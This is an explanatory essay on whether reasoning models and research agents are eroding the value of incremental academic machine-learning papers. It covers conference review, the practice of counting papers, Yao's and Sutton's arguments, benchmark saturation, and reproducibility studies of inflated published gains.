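# Will AI That Can Reason Reduce the Value of Academic Machine-Learning Research?

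## How academic machine-learning research is produced and valued

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Both companies and universities do research in it. At universities, doctoral students do much of the experimental work and publish it mainly as eight- or nine-page papers at a few large annual conferences. A common type of paper changes one part of a known method and reports a small gain on a standard test. AI systems can now find many such gains by themselves, and the conferences receive more papers than they can review well. Some researchers conclude that academic papers, and the PhDs students earn by writing them, are losing value.

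That claim is hard to judge as it stands because a paper can be valuable in several ways. This section first describes how an ordinary paper is produced.

### The life of a conference paper

A PhD student working on image classification, the task of assigning a picture to one of several categories, might start by choosing a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the results. In CIFAR-10, the problem is to sort tiny images into ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships, and the usual metric is the share of images that a method labels correctly. More than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 results, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent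 Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

The student also needs a baseline, an existing method to compare with the new one. Suppose the baseline labels 95.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The student changes one step of the training procedure and reaches 95.4%, which is 40 more images labelled correctly. If no published method scores higher, this result is the new state of the art, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines as the most favourable score on a benchmark's metrics. A paper whose main contribution is a modest change like this and the measured gain from it is called an incremental paper.

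The computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that any newly discovered fact about nature is a contribution, however small, but that anyone can create a new program, so its maker "must show that the creation is better". The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, based its 1999 advice to universities on this point. *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* gives equal weight to the size of an improvement and the link between the improvement and an idea. Machine learning has since put more weight on the size of the improvement. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" under which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by outperforming the state of the art.

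What does a gain of 0.4 points establish? A benchmark score is an average over the evaluation set. For a model f and n examples, the measured error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ gives the error on a single example. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that together let this average stand in for the error on new data: the evaluation examples are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error of one score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the student's gain is a little under twice the uncertainty on either number. Thousands of groups tuning their methods against the same public images also strain the condition of independence. In practice the damage has been smaller than statistical theory would suggest. The Max Planck Institute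 for Intelligent Systems reports that the ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their ranking on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, whereas the accuracy figures themselves do not carry over from one dataset to another. A small gain can therefore be good evidence that one method beats another and poor evidence of how well either will do elsewhere.

The student and the co-authors then submit the paper, usually to NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) or ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. ICML aims for three reviews per paper. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), each reviewer grades quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from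 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

Before that decision, authors may reply to the reviewers, and at NeurIPS the reply can include new results. Neither NeurIPS nor ICML accepts a revised paper at this stage. ICLR does, and lets the main text grow from nine pages to ten for new results. The blog post *ICML 2026 Submission Experience* (lumliolum, 2026) describes this exchange for one mainly theoretical paper. Four reviewers each gave it a 3. After the authors replied, two of them raised their scores to 4, the most confident reviewer stayed at 3, and ICML rejected the paper.

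Conferences reject most of the papers they receive in any given round. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, about one in four, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. The calendar makes this easy, since one paper can go through ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR within a year. ICML closed submissions for 2026 on January 28 and ended its discussion between reviewers and authors on April 7. Reviewing at NeurIPS began on May 29, and ICLR takes submissions in the autumn.

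### Why the field publishes at conferences and counts the papers

Most sciences publish their main results in journals, but computer science favors conferences. Vardi, in *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*, a 2009 editorial, knew of no other scientific community that treats conferences as its primary outlet, and dated the practice to the early 1980s. Lance Fortnow, writing in Communications of the ACM the same year, attributed it to computer science being a young, fast-moving discipline with no publishing tradition, which grew up when air travel had made meetings practical. CRA's 1999 memo made the practice policy, ranking conferences above journals for experimental work because a paper reached print in seven months instead of one to two years, received four or five reviews instead of two or three, and was presented publicly to the author's peers. Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues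 (2026), in *Beyond Journals*, add that companies find it convenient to see a year's main results in one place.

Some of these reasons have weakened. Researchers now post preprints online, so nobody has to wait for a conference to read a result. Fortnow argued that two or three careful journal reports are worth more than four or five rushed ones, and Vardi noted that only a small fraction of conference papers ever get a journal version that could be carefully refereed. Conferences have still kept their position, which Fortnow explained by saying that their main function had become rating papers and people.

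When computer scientists judge applicants for an academic post, Fortnow wrote, they look first at the quality and quantity of the conferences where the applicants' work has appeared. According to Tapolcai and colleagues, the Technion in Israel requires doctoral students to have a first-author paper at a top conference before they may defend, and juries for Hungarian excellence grants give conference papers significant weight. To express the convention as a formula, the same researchers count a paper as one unit if it appeared at a conference in the highest category of CORE, a ranking that covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A paper in the next category counts as a third of a unit, and papers in lower categories count for less. In their experience, three units give a researcher a strong chance of a post abroad, and twelve are competitive at leading universities. In software engineering, a neighbouring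 field, *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) repeats the saying that a new PhD needs ten good papers to get a good academic interview. It also describes a feedback loop in which applicants who believe that employers rank them by number of papers write more papers, and the number then rises for everyone.

CRA has opposed this practice for years. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, by Friedman and Schneider, asked departments to stress a small number of high-quality contributions. A decade later, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the advice. It suggested that departments find this hard to follow because the field has become so broad, and its output so large, that some evaluators cannot read a candidate's work fully and critically. Counting papers takes less time, but it makes comparisons between specialities misleading.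 The same group notes in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) that a PhD yields two or three papers in some areas of computing, while students in others publish several a year.

When researchers are judged by how many papers they publish, incremental papers become more attractive to write. Koch and Peterson, social scientists quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), argue that when only state-of-the-art accuracy earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to advance proven methods in small steps. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, adds that the same incentive favours large laboratories, which have the computing power to win through scale, and proposes that reviewers judge a paper by whether its idea predicts some observable behaviour in a model. Conferences have moved a little in this direction. NeurIPS now lets authors label a paper as theory,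 as a negative result or as a risky concept with preliminary evidence, and reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot match the state of the art at first. It still expects most submissions to fall under the "general" label.

### Three kinds of value

The student's paper can be valuable as new knowledge, as a credential and as training.

New knowledge is what other people can learn from the paper or build on. Amato and colleagues recognise several forms of it: an artifact that does something nobody could do before, an empirical demonstration, a better research method, and a theoretical insight. In the student's paper, the new knowledge is that a particular change to training improves accuracy and, ideally, why it does.

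Acceptance at a conference is a credential that shows outsiders that experts have examined the work. The organisers of ICLR list this as one reason for peer review. The impact of research may take years to become clear, and institutions have to allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power in the meantime.

Doing research trains students to choose a question, build a fair comparison, recognise when a promising result came from a bug, and defend a claim against sceptical readers. They keep these skills whatever happens to the paper. For many employers this training is the main product of a doctorate, and Tapolcai and colleagues call supplying highly qualified workers to industry a fundamental objective of doctoral education.

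A paper can have some of these kinds of value without the others. The Gödel Prize recognizes outstanding journal papers in theoretical computer science. By Fortnow's count in 2009, nearly half of the winning papers had first been rejected by the top theory conferences or had never appeared there. Those papers lacked the credential that hiring committees look at first, but their theorems were just as true and the people who proved them had learned just as much. A paper's findings can also lose their value while the paper remains a credential. Researchers once competed to improve handwritten-digit recognition on a benchmark called MNIST, where current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy and researchers regard the problem as solved. A small gain on MNIST from twenty years ago no longer helps anyone read digits, but the paper that reported it is still on its author's CV.

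### Reasoning models and agents

The current worry comes from two developments in AI, reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful outcomes), to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. The student's project consists largely of these steps.

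By late 2026 the leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by how long the same tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve for each agent relating the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. In January 2026 METR raised the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, partly so that the test could still measure stronger models. Measurements at that length are rough because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest. Developers now advertise research as a use for their models. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents that model as the company's most capable for technical work and claims advances in coding and the sciences.

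### The question, and three causes that people run together

The question is which kind of value is falling, for which kinds of paper, and why. Writers on the subject often treat three separate causes as one.

Papers can lose value when general models absorb specialised methods. If the next large model classifies images better than a student's modified network without using the student's change, the student's paper has lost much of its worth as knowledge. The researcher Shunyu Yao expects this outcome from what Yao calls the general recipe for building such models. It could happen even if no AI system ever wrote a paper and every submission got a careful review. Papers whose only finding is a performance gain would be most affected. A paper that explains why a change works may remain useful after the method is replaced.

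Agents also produce papers. A student's change may be useful, but if an agent could have found it in an afternoon, the paper is weaker evidence of its author's ability. The paper's value as a credential falls first, and training suffers too if students hand over the steps they used to learn from. The agent's result may still be new knowledge if it is correct and somebody needed it. The ICLR organisers doubt that this is always so, and complain of "paper-shaped objects" from users who cannot verify the claims in them.

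The remaining cause is a shortage of qualified reviewers, which predates capable AI. Fortnow complained in 2009 that too many papers were being submitted for too few conference slots. The ICLR organisers say that much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools could contribute substantively to research, and that newcomers to the field far outnumber experts. NeurIPS submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and its 2025 chairs acknowledged that recruiting reviewers on this scale brings in less experienced people and makes the process noisier. Noisier decisions make acceptance a weaker credential, even for an excellent paper written without any help from AI.

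The causes do reinforce one another. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the ICML chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues say that generative AI has worsened a flood of submissions that do not necessarily advance the field, including "thinly sliced" sets of papers with small variations on one theme. But the causes need different remedies. ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions for 2027, and authors who have never published at a major conference to one. Such caps may get the student's paper a more attentive reviewer, but they cannot stop a general model from making the paper's method unnecessary.

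## The argument that general models make incremental methods obsolete

In April 2025 Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the blog post *The Second Half*. Yao divides the history of AI into a first half, in which researchers competed to invent methods, and a second half, now starting, in which choosing problems and measuring progress on them will matter more. The argument rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

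### The old cycle and the general recipe

In the first half, researchers invented a training method or a model that raised the score on a benchmark. When scores got high, somebody built a harder benchmark and the cycle repeated. Methods got most of the credit. Yao points out that ImageNet has less than a third as many citations as AlexNet, the neural network that became famous for its ImageNet results. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has more than 160,000 citations, while the workshop report that introduced its main translation benchmark has about 1,300. Yao thinks it made sense at the time to value methods more. Inventing a method was harder than defining a task, since a benchmark designer could usually turn something people already did, such as translation or chess, into a test. A good method could also be used more widely, as when researchers applied the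 Transformer, first built for translation, to vision and reinforcement learning.

Yao then argues that all this work has produced a general recipe, which combines pre-training on massive amounts of text, large-scale data and computing power, and the idea of letting a model reason as well as act. Yao explains why these ingredients work together by dividing reinforcement learning into three parts: the algorithm by which an agent learns, the environment it acts in, and its priors, or what it knows before it starts. Researchers spent decades on the algorithms. OpenAI then worked on environments, and tried to turn the internet and the computer into games that an agent could learn to win. Its agents mastered the video game Dota, but skill in one domain did not transfer to another, and they never came close to using a computer or browsing the web. Yao thinks they lacked priors, which language pre-training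 later supplied.

In 2019, Yao noticed that pre-training was not enough by itself while building CALM, an agent for text-based adventure games that started from a pre-trained language model. CALM needed millions of training steps to improve at one game, and what it learned did not help it with the next. People do better at an unfamiliar game because they can stop and think. They might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest might hold one. Yao's later method, ReAct, lets an agent do something similar by treating a written thought as one more kind of action. In classical theory this should make learning hopeless, because there are endlessly many thoughts to choose from and none of them changes anything in the game. Yao thinks it works because a pre-trained model was trained on so much reasoning that it can pick thoughts that are likely to help,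 but admits that this is an intuition and not a full account.

Yao argues that the recipe works on many tasks at once, so a new method for one task might improve performance on it by 5%, while the next model in OpenAI's o-series, its first line of reasoning models, improves it by 30% without targeting that task. These numbers are illustrative, and Yao cites no measurement for them. Yao adds that building a harder benchmark helps only briefly, because the recipe soon solves that one too.

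Yao concludes that if methods and harder tests both stop being worthwhile, researchers should question how they evaluate AI. AI systems have beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on bar exams, yet Yao thinks the economy has barely changed. Yao calls this the utility problem and suspects that it arises because tests differ from real work. A typical test gives an agent its instructions once and scores the result, whereas a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Tests also treat tasks as independent, but a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code with every fix.

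Yao does leave room for new methods, recommending a cycle in which researchers design an evaluation that reflects real usefulness, then solve it with the recipe or add a new component where the recipe fails. Yao expects the recipe to "crush" incremental methods tested under the old assumptions, and a large share of conference papers propose such methods.

### Sutton's earlier version

The idea that general methods win is older than language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. Most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only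 slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. In chess, for example, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game. A doctorate usually spans several projects, so on Sutton's timescale general methods could overtake a student's first paper before the student defends a thesis.

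Sutton and Yao give academics different advice. If Sutton is right, researchers should look for methods that improve with more computing power, and there may be many left to find. Yao thinks researchers have already found a method good enough for most existing tests, so the scarce skill is choosing which problems to apply it to.

In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) objected that Sutton's success stories owe a good deal to human design. The convolutional networks that transformed image recognition, for instance, work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture. The same could be said of Yao's recipe, since somebody had to think of treating a thought as an action. But both ideas apply to a very wide range of tasks. Sutton's argument is more damaging to ideas that encode the details of one task,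 as a modified method that gains 0.4 points on one dataset often does.

### Benchmarks have worn out as Yao predicted

Yao expected models to solve new benchmarks increasingly quickly, and the record since then supports this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release, meaning that scores become too high to distinguish between models. It therefore has to put many short-lived tests on a common scale to track progress over longer periods.

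By May 2026, the usual format for AI reasoning tests was obsolete, according to *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In this format, tasks consist only of text, human experts can finish them in several hours, and a program can easily grade the answers. Epoch AI's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that had stayed difficult for AI models unusually long. It reports the same for many classic tests in science, mathematics and coding.

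Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one feature of the old format. One option is to add pictures. Its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked which step first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Other options are to set longer tasks, accept answers that only people can grade, or pose problems that no human expert has solved. These unsolved problems include open mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check, and optimisation problems with no top score, such as speeding up numerical software.

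This supports Yao's claim about old benchmarks better than it supports the claim that methods no longer matter. On an optimisation problem with no ceiling, a better method still produces a better score, although an agent may find that method. The saturated tests were also written for general language models, so GPQA's saturation is weak evidence about the benchmarks academics use for medical scans or robot control.

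### How long a five-point lead lasts

A small calculation shows what Yao's argument needs in order to work. Suppose a general model solves 50% of the tasks on a benchmark, and a student's specialised method, built on top of that model, solves 55%. General models gain 10 points a year on this benchmark. If each new model makes the student's method redundant, the student's lead in points after t years is

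L(t) = 5 − 10t,

which reaches zero after six months. More generally, a lead of d points lasts d/g years when general models gain g points a year. With Yao's own figures, 5 against 30, the lead would last two months if the 30 points arrived evenly over a year. If they arrived in a single release, it would disappear that day.

Conference review takes up a large part of those six months. On the 2026 calendar, a student who submitted to ICML with a new 5-point lead would have had 3.1 points left when the discussion with reviewers closed. If ICML rejected the paper and the student sent it to NeurIPS, the lead would have been down to 1.7 points when reviewing began there, and a general model would have been ahead before the ICLR round. A correct result could therefore be out of date before publication. If the student had compared the method with a weak baseline, the true lead would have been smaller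 from the beginning.

General models may also improve faster over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speed-up began around April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. If progress on the student's benchmark doubled from 10 points a year to 20, the lead would last three months.

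This argument assumes that the new model replaces the method. If the method instead fixes something that every new model still gets wrong, the student can apply it to each one. If it adds 5 points every time, the lead stays at 5 points however fast general models improve.

A constant 5 points is unrealistic near the top of the scale, because there are fewer errors left to fix. It is more plausible that a useful method removes a fixed share of the errors. If the student's method removes one error in ten, the scores develop like this:

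| Year | General model | Same model with the method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 4 |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | 3 |
| 3 | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| 4 | 90% | 91% | 1 |

The method is as good in year 4 as in year 0, but it now adds little to the benchmark score. On a test with 500 tasks, the standard error of a 90% score is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the gain. A reviewer who looked only at the headline scores would conclude that the method was obsolete in both versions of the example, although it still works in the second.

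How well Yao's argument applies to a particular paper depends on whether the paper's method would still improve the next model. The argument is strong when a method, such as a prompt that reminds a model to check its arithmetic, makes up for a weakness that more training will remove anyway. It is weaker when the next model's developers would also want to use the method.

### Methods that survive the next model

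Methods that save computing power are the clearest exception. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a leftward shift in the curve that plots a model's capability against the computing power used to train it. After such a shift, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, or get more capability from the same amount. These methods remain useful when a company buys more chips, because they also increase the capability it can get from the new chips.

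A better cost-saving method can still replace it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a method that halves the cost of training is equivalent to less than five months of the field's progress. The saving lasts if later methods build on this one, but if they replace it, the student is back in the first version of the example, with a lead of a few months.

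Some academic methods have lasted much longer than that. In 2016 a group at the University of Toronto introduced layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a neural network to keep training stable. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that it sped up the much smaller networks of that time and that developers still often use it in current models. Parts of Yao's recipe also come from a university. According to DataFunTalk's *How Shunyu Yao is Shaping the Second Half of AI with Agents*, Yao earned a doctorate at Princeton before joining OpenAI, and ReAct is among Yao's best-known works. These cases show that academic methods can become part of the general recipe. They don't show how often that happens, and both methods are far better known than a typical conference paper.

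Patel and Han (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known way of building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, and a simple model that adds them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. In this experiment, a good architecture stayed useful when better data came along, as the additive version of the example requires.

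The sizes of the gains are less encouraging for people who publish new architectures. The main published improvements together produced a factor of 3.7 over six years, or about 1.24 a year. Patel and Han warn against judging the value of methods by this figure, because they think model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible. Without changes that keep training stable and make better use of memory, developers could not have used the extra computing power.

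Patel and Han could not test that contribution with models as small as theirs, and university researchers face the same difficulty. Many methods help only slightly, or even hurt, at small scale and become valuable as training runs grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiment used 10^19. A student limited to runs of that size could discover such a method, measure almost no gain, and never submit it, or could publish a change that works well on small models and does nothing for large ones. Conference papers compare methods at whatever scale the researchers' computing budgets allow, so they are a poor guide to which gains will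 transfer to larger runs.

### Who finds the methods

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, written in December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outside estimates had assumed. Kaplan's account runs against what Sutton's essay might suggest, that progress comes mostly from computing power and that clever methods matter little. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

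Figures that Kaplan published suggest that changing how developers train a model can matter more than making it better at predicting text. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same pretraining loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. Kaplan attributes gains like these to large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than any of the three, scored only 137. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the comparison does not separate the method from the resources spent on it.

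Kaplan's statement is good news for anyone who believes that methods matter, but less clearly so for academics. The methods behind the o-series and recent Claude models came from companies that do not publish all of them, and these methods improve performance across many tasks instead of adding a few points on one. Patel and Han's published improvements, data and models together, amount to about 1.9 times a year, well short of the sixfold estimate for the field. One of these figures covers only small-scale pre-training, so the gap between them does not measure how much progress companies keep secret. But the gap is large enough that much of the field's progress could be work that academics neither did nor can see.

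AI systems may also find the methods themselves. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that many past improvements in training data seem like something an automated researcher could discover by training on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. Agents have already beaten published methods on some tasks. So even if algorithmic progress remains the main source of better models, a person's ability to find small algorithmic improvements could become less valuable.

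### How much of the work is new

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that if agents take over the routine part of research, human effort stays in proportion to the truly new share of the work, however capable the agents become. Gusev and Bernal Neira, engineers at Purdue University, cite this analysis in a September 2026 paper on research by groups of agents.

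Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Those are the novel decisions, and the person has to specify each one. The person must also check the agent's output, correct its mistakes and divide the task into pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these costs grows with the size of the task. Total human effort is then

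H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the c terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work. Better agents make the c terms smaller, but as long as ν is above zero, a task twice as long needs twice the human effort.

Liang simulates a case in which 30% of decisions are novel. With an ordinary agent, a person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision. With a stronger agent that catches most of its own errors, this drops to 0.36, of which 0.30 goes to specifying the novel decisions. Further improvement in the agent can remove only the remaining 0.06. By the same reasoning, if a tenth of a project is novel work that only people can do, agents can make the project at most ten times as fast, even if they do everything else instantly.

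Liang acknowledges that much of this follows directly from the assumptions, and calls the proof that effort grows in proportion "essentially bookkeeping". The simulation uses the same assumptions, so it cannot confirm them. The analysis is useful for identifying when the conclusion fails. If an agent could learn during a task, the novel share would shrink as the work went on, and human effort might grow much more slowly than the task. If a person can state the goal completely at the start and a program can check the result, human effort need not grow with the task. Liang's examples include tuning a model's settings and optimising chip designs.

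An incremental benchmark paper comes very close to that last case, because the benchmark fixes the goal and a program computes the score. Liang's analysis is therefore no defence of such papers, even though its main conclusion sounds reassuring about human researchers. Liang and Yao agree that the researchers still needed are those working on questions where somebody has to decide what a good answer would look like.

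Even there, the protection may be temporary, because Liang defines novelty relative to what the agent already knows. Once developers train next year's model on the papers that solved similar problems, a problem that is novel for this year's model may be routine. Liang also assumes that a person sets the goals, and does not model agents that choose their own.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, challenge that assumption. They gave their agents a topic, literature and tools but no scientific ideas, and received research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and they argue that agents can already do much of the incremental work that makes up most progress in theoretical fields. Most of the human effort moved to Liang's verification term.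 They estimate that it would take months to review everything the agents wrote in a few weeks.

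## What re-examinations of published benchmark gains found

How much academics lose when agents take over writing incremental papers depends partly on how valuable those papers were when people wrote them. Researchers studied the value of such papers before agents could do research, mostly by re-running published methods under equal conditions. In several areas, most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. Other re-examinations found that benchmarks still ranked methods fairly reliably.

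### Gains over a weak baseline

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four common faults in machine-learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, using mathematics to impress readers, choosing misleading names for technical ideas, and failing to identify where a gain came from. A paper with the last fault might change several things at once without an ablation, a test that removes the changes one at a time to see which of them matter.

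One of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples comes from language modelling, where Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of improvements that researchers had credited to new network designs. The gains came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as how large a step the network takes at each update. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, scored best. Lipton and Steinhardt think reviewers contribute to the problem by rewarding technical novelty, which encourages authors to present tuning as invention. They wrote to start a debate, drew examples from their own papers as well as other people's, and did not measure how common the faults were.

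Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce published results on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or articles to users. They searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for choosing a short list of recommendations. For each paper they looked for working code and at least one of the original datasets, and wrote to its authors if either was missing. They could reproduce 7 of the 18.

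They then added simple methods to the comparison, such as recommending whatever similar users had chosen, and tried 35 configurations of each. For the neural networks, they used the best settings originally reported. Six of the seven networks did not consistently beat the simple methods. On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everybody placed a user's hidden choice in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural network. Another network beat every simple method by a wide margin, but only on the published split into training and test data. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that this split did not look random. When they split the data randomly, as the network's paper described, the network did about as well as recommending popular items.

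The seventh method beat the simple ones by 10% to 20%, but a tuned linear method from 2011 came within about 5% of it and tied with it on one of the main measures. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

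Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call the result "phantom progress". It can accumulate because researchers use one another's methods as baselines. One of the re-run networks had become a standard baseline for newer ones, although tuned simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear method beat it on another. A later author could honestly report outperforming that network with a method that was no better than older ones.

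A similar re-examination, *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020), found some real progress in metric learning, but far less than earlier papers had reported. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face verification. Much of the research proposes new loss functions, the formulas for the error that training reduces. Many papers reported more than double the performance of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, but the comparisons were often unequal. A widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than its competitors. On a benchmark of bird photographs, the newer network scored 48.7% before any metric learning, against 41.1% for the older one. In another case, the code froze part of the network, which added about two points, and the paper did not mention it.

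Some of the low scores reported for the contrastive loss seem to come from a 2016 paper whose code used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Most later authors copied these scores instead of running the old method themselves.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 loss functions on three datasets with the same network and tuning procedure. Accuracy was roughly flat from the 2006 methods to the 2019 ones. The best newer loss on each dataset beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on photographs of cars and 3.1 points on products, but trailed it by 0.4 points on birds. The losses that won on cars and products both came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons, although losses from within the field came within half a point of them. When a paper's gain disappears, the paper also loses much of its explanatory value,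 because any theory it offered for the gain explained an effect that did not exist.

### Rebuilding 255 papers from their text

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) examined whether a reader could rebuild a method from the paper alone. The sample contained 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 and excluded any paper whose code Raff had seen before successfully reproducing its results. An attempt succeeded if the new code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, and the measured gains could be smaller than those reported. For example, a paper that reported a 700-fold speedup would pass if Raff measured a 300-fold one.

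Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5% of those attempted. Papers that needed fewer readings were more likely to be reproduced, as were papers that specified their hyperparameters or whose authors answered email. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. Neither did the year of publication, so Raff suggests that machine learning either has no reproducibility crisis or has had one for decades.

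The 63.5% is not an estimate for the whole field, because Raff chose papers out of personal interest and may have caused some of the failures. It also measures something different from the studies of recommender systems and metric learning, because a paper could pass if its method again beat the competitors its authors had chosen, even weak ones. Some of the 162 successes may therefore be accurate reports of gains that would disappear against a better baseline.

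### What picking the best run does to a score

A researcher can also produce a false gain by running an experiment many times and reporting the best result. Training a neural network involves chance, for instance in its starting weights and in the order in which it sees the examples, so two runs of identical code give different scores. Suppose these scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 points. The student from the first section makes a change that does nothing, trains the network n times and reports only the highest score. The probability that all n runs stay below the true average plus x is

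P(best < x) = Φ(x/σ)ⁿ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. From this one can work out how far the best run will lie above the true average:

| Runs tried | Average lead of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 points |
| 5 | 0.35 points |
| 10 | 0.46 points |
| 20 | 0.56 points |
| 100 | 0.75 points |

With 20 runs, the best run's expected lead over the average is larger than the 0.4 points the student's paper reports. The chance that at least one run beats the average by 0.4 points or more is about 85%.

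Reporting only the best of 20 worthless ideas, or of 20 settings that make no real difference, produces the same apparent gain as reporting the best of 20 runs of the same code. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric-learning authors had no separate validation data, and that many checked the test score at regular intervals during a single training run and reported the highest one. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the same fault in the code of two recommender papers. Scores from one run resemble each other more than scores from separate runs, so picking the highest adds less than the table suggests, but it always biases the result upwards.

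If the student also ran the baseline 20 times and reported the best score, both scores would be inflated by about 0.56 points and the advantage would vanish on average. The false gain comes from unequal effort. Even researchers who don't intend to mislead anyone have good reason to try many versions of their own method and little reason to do so for a competitor's.

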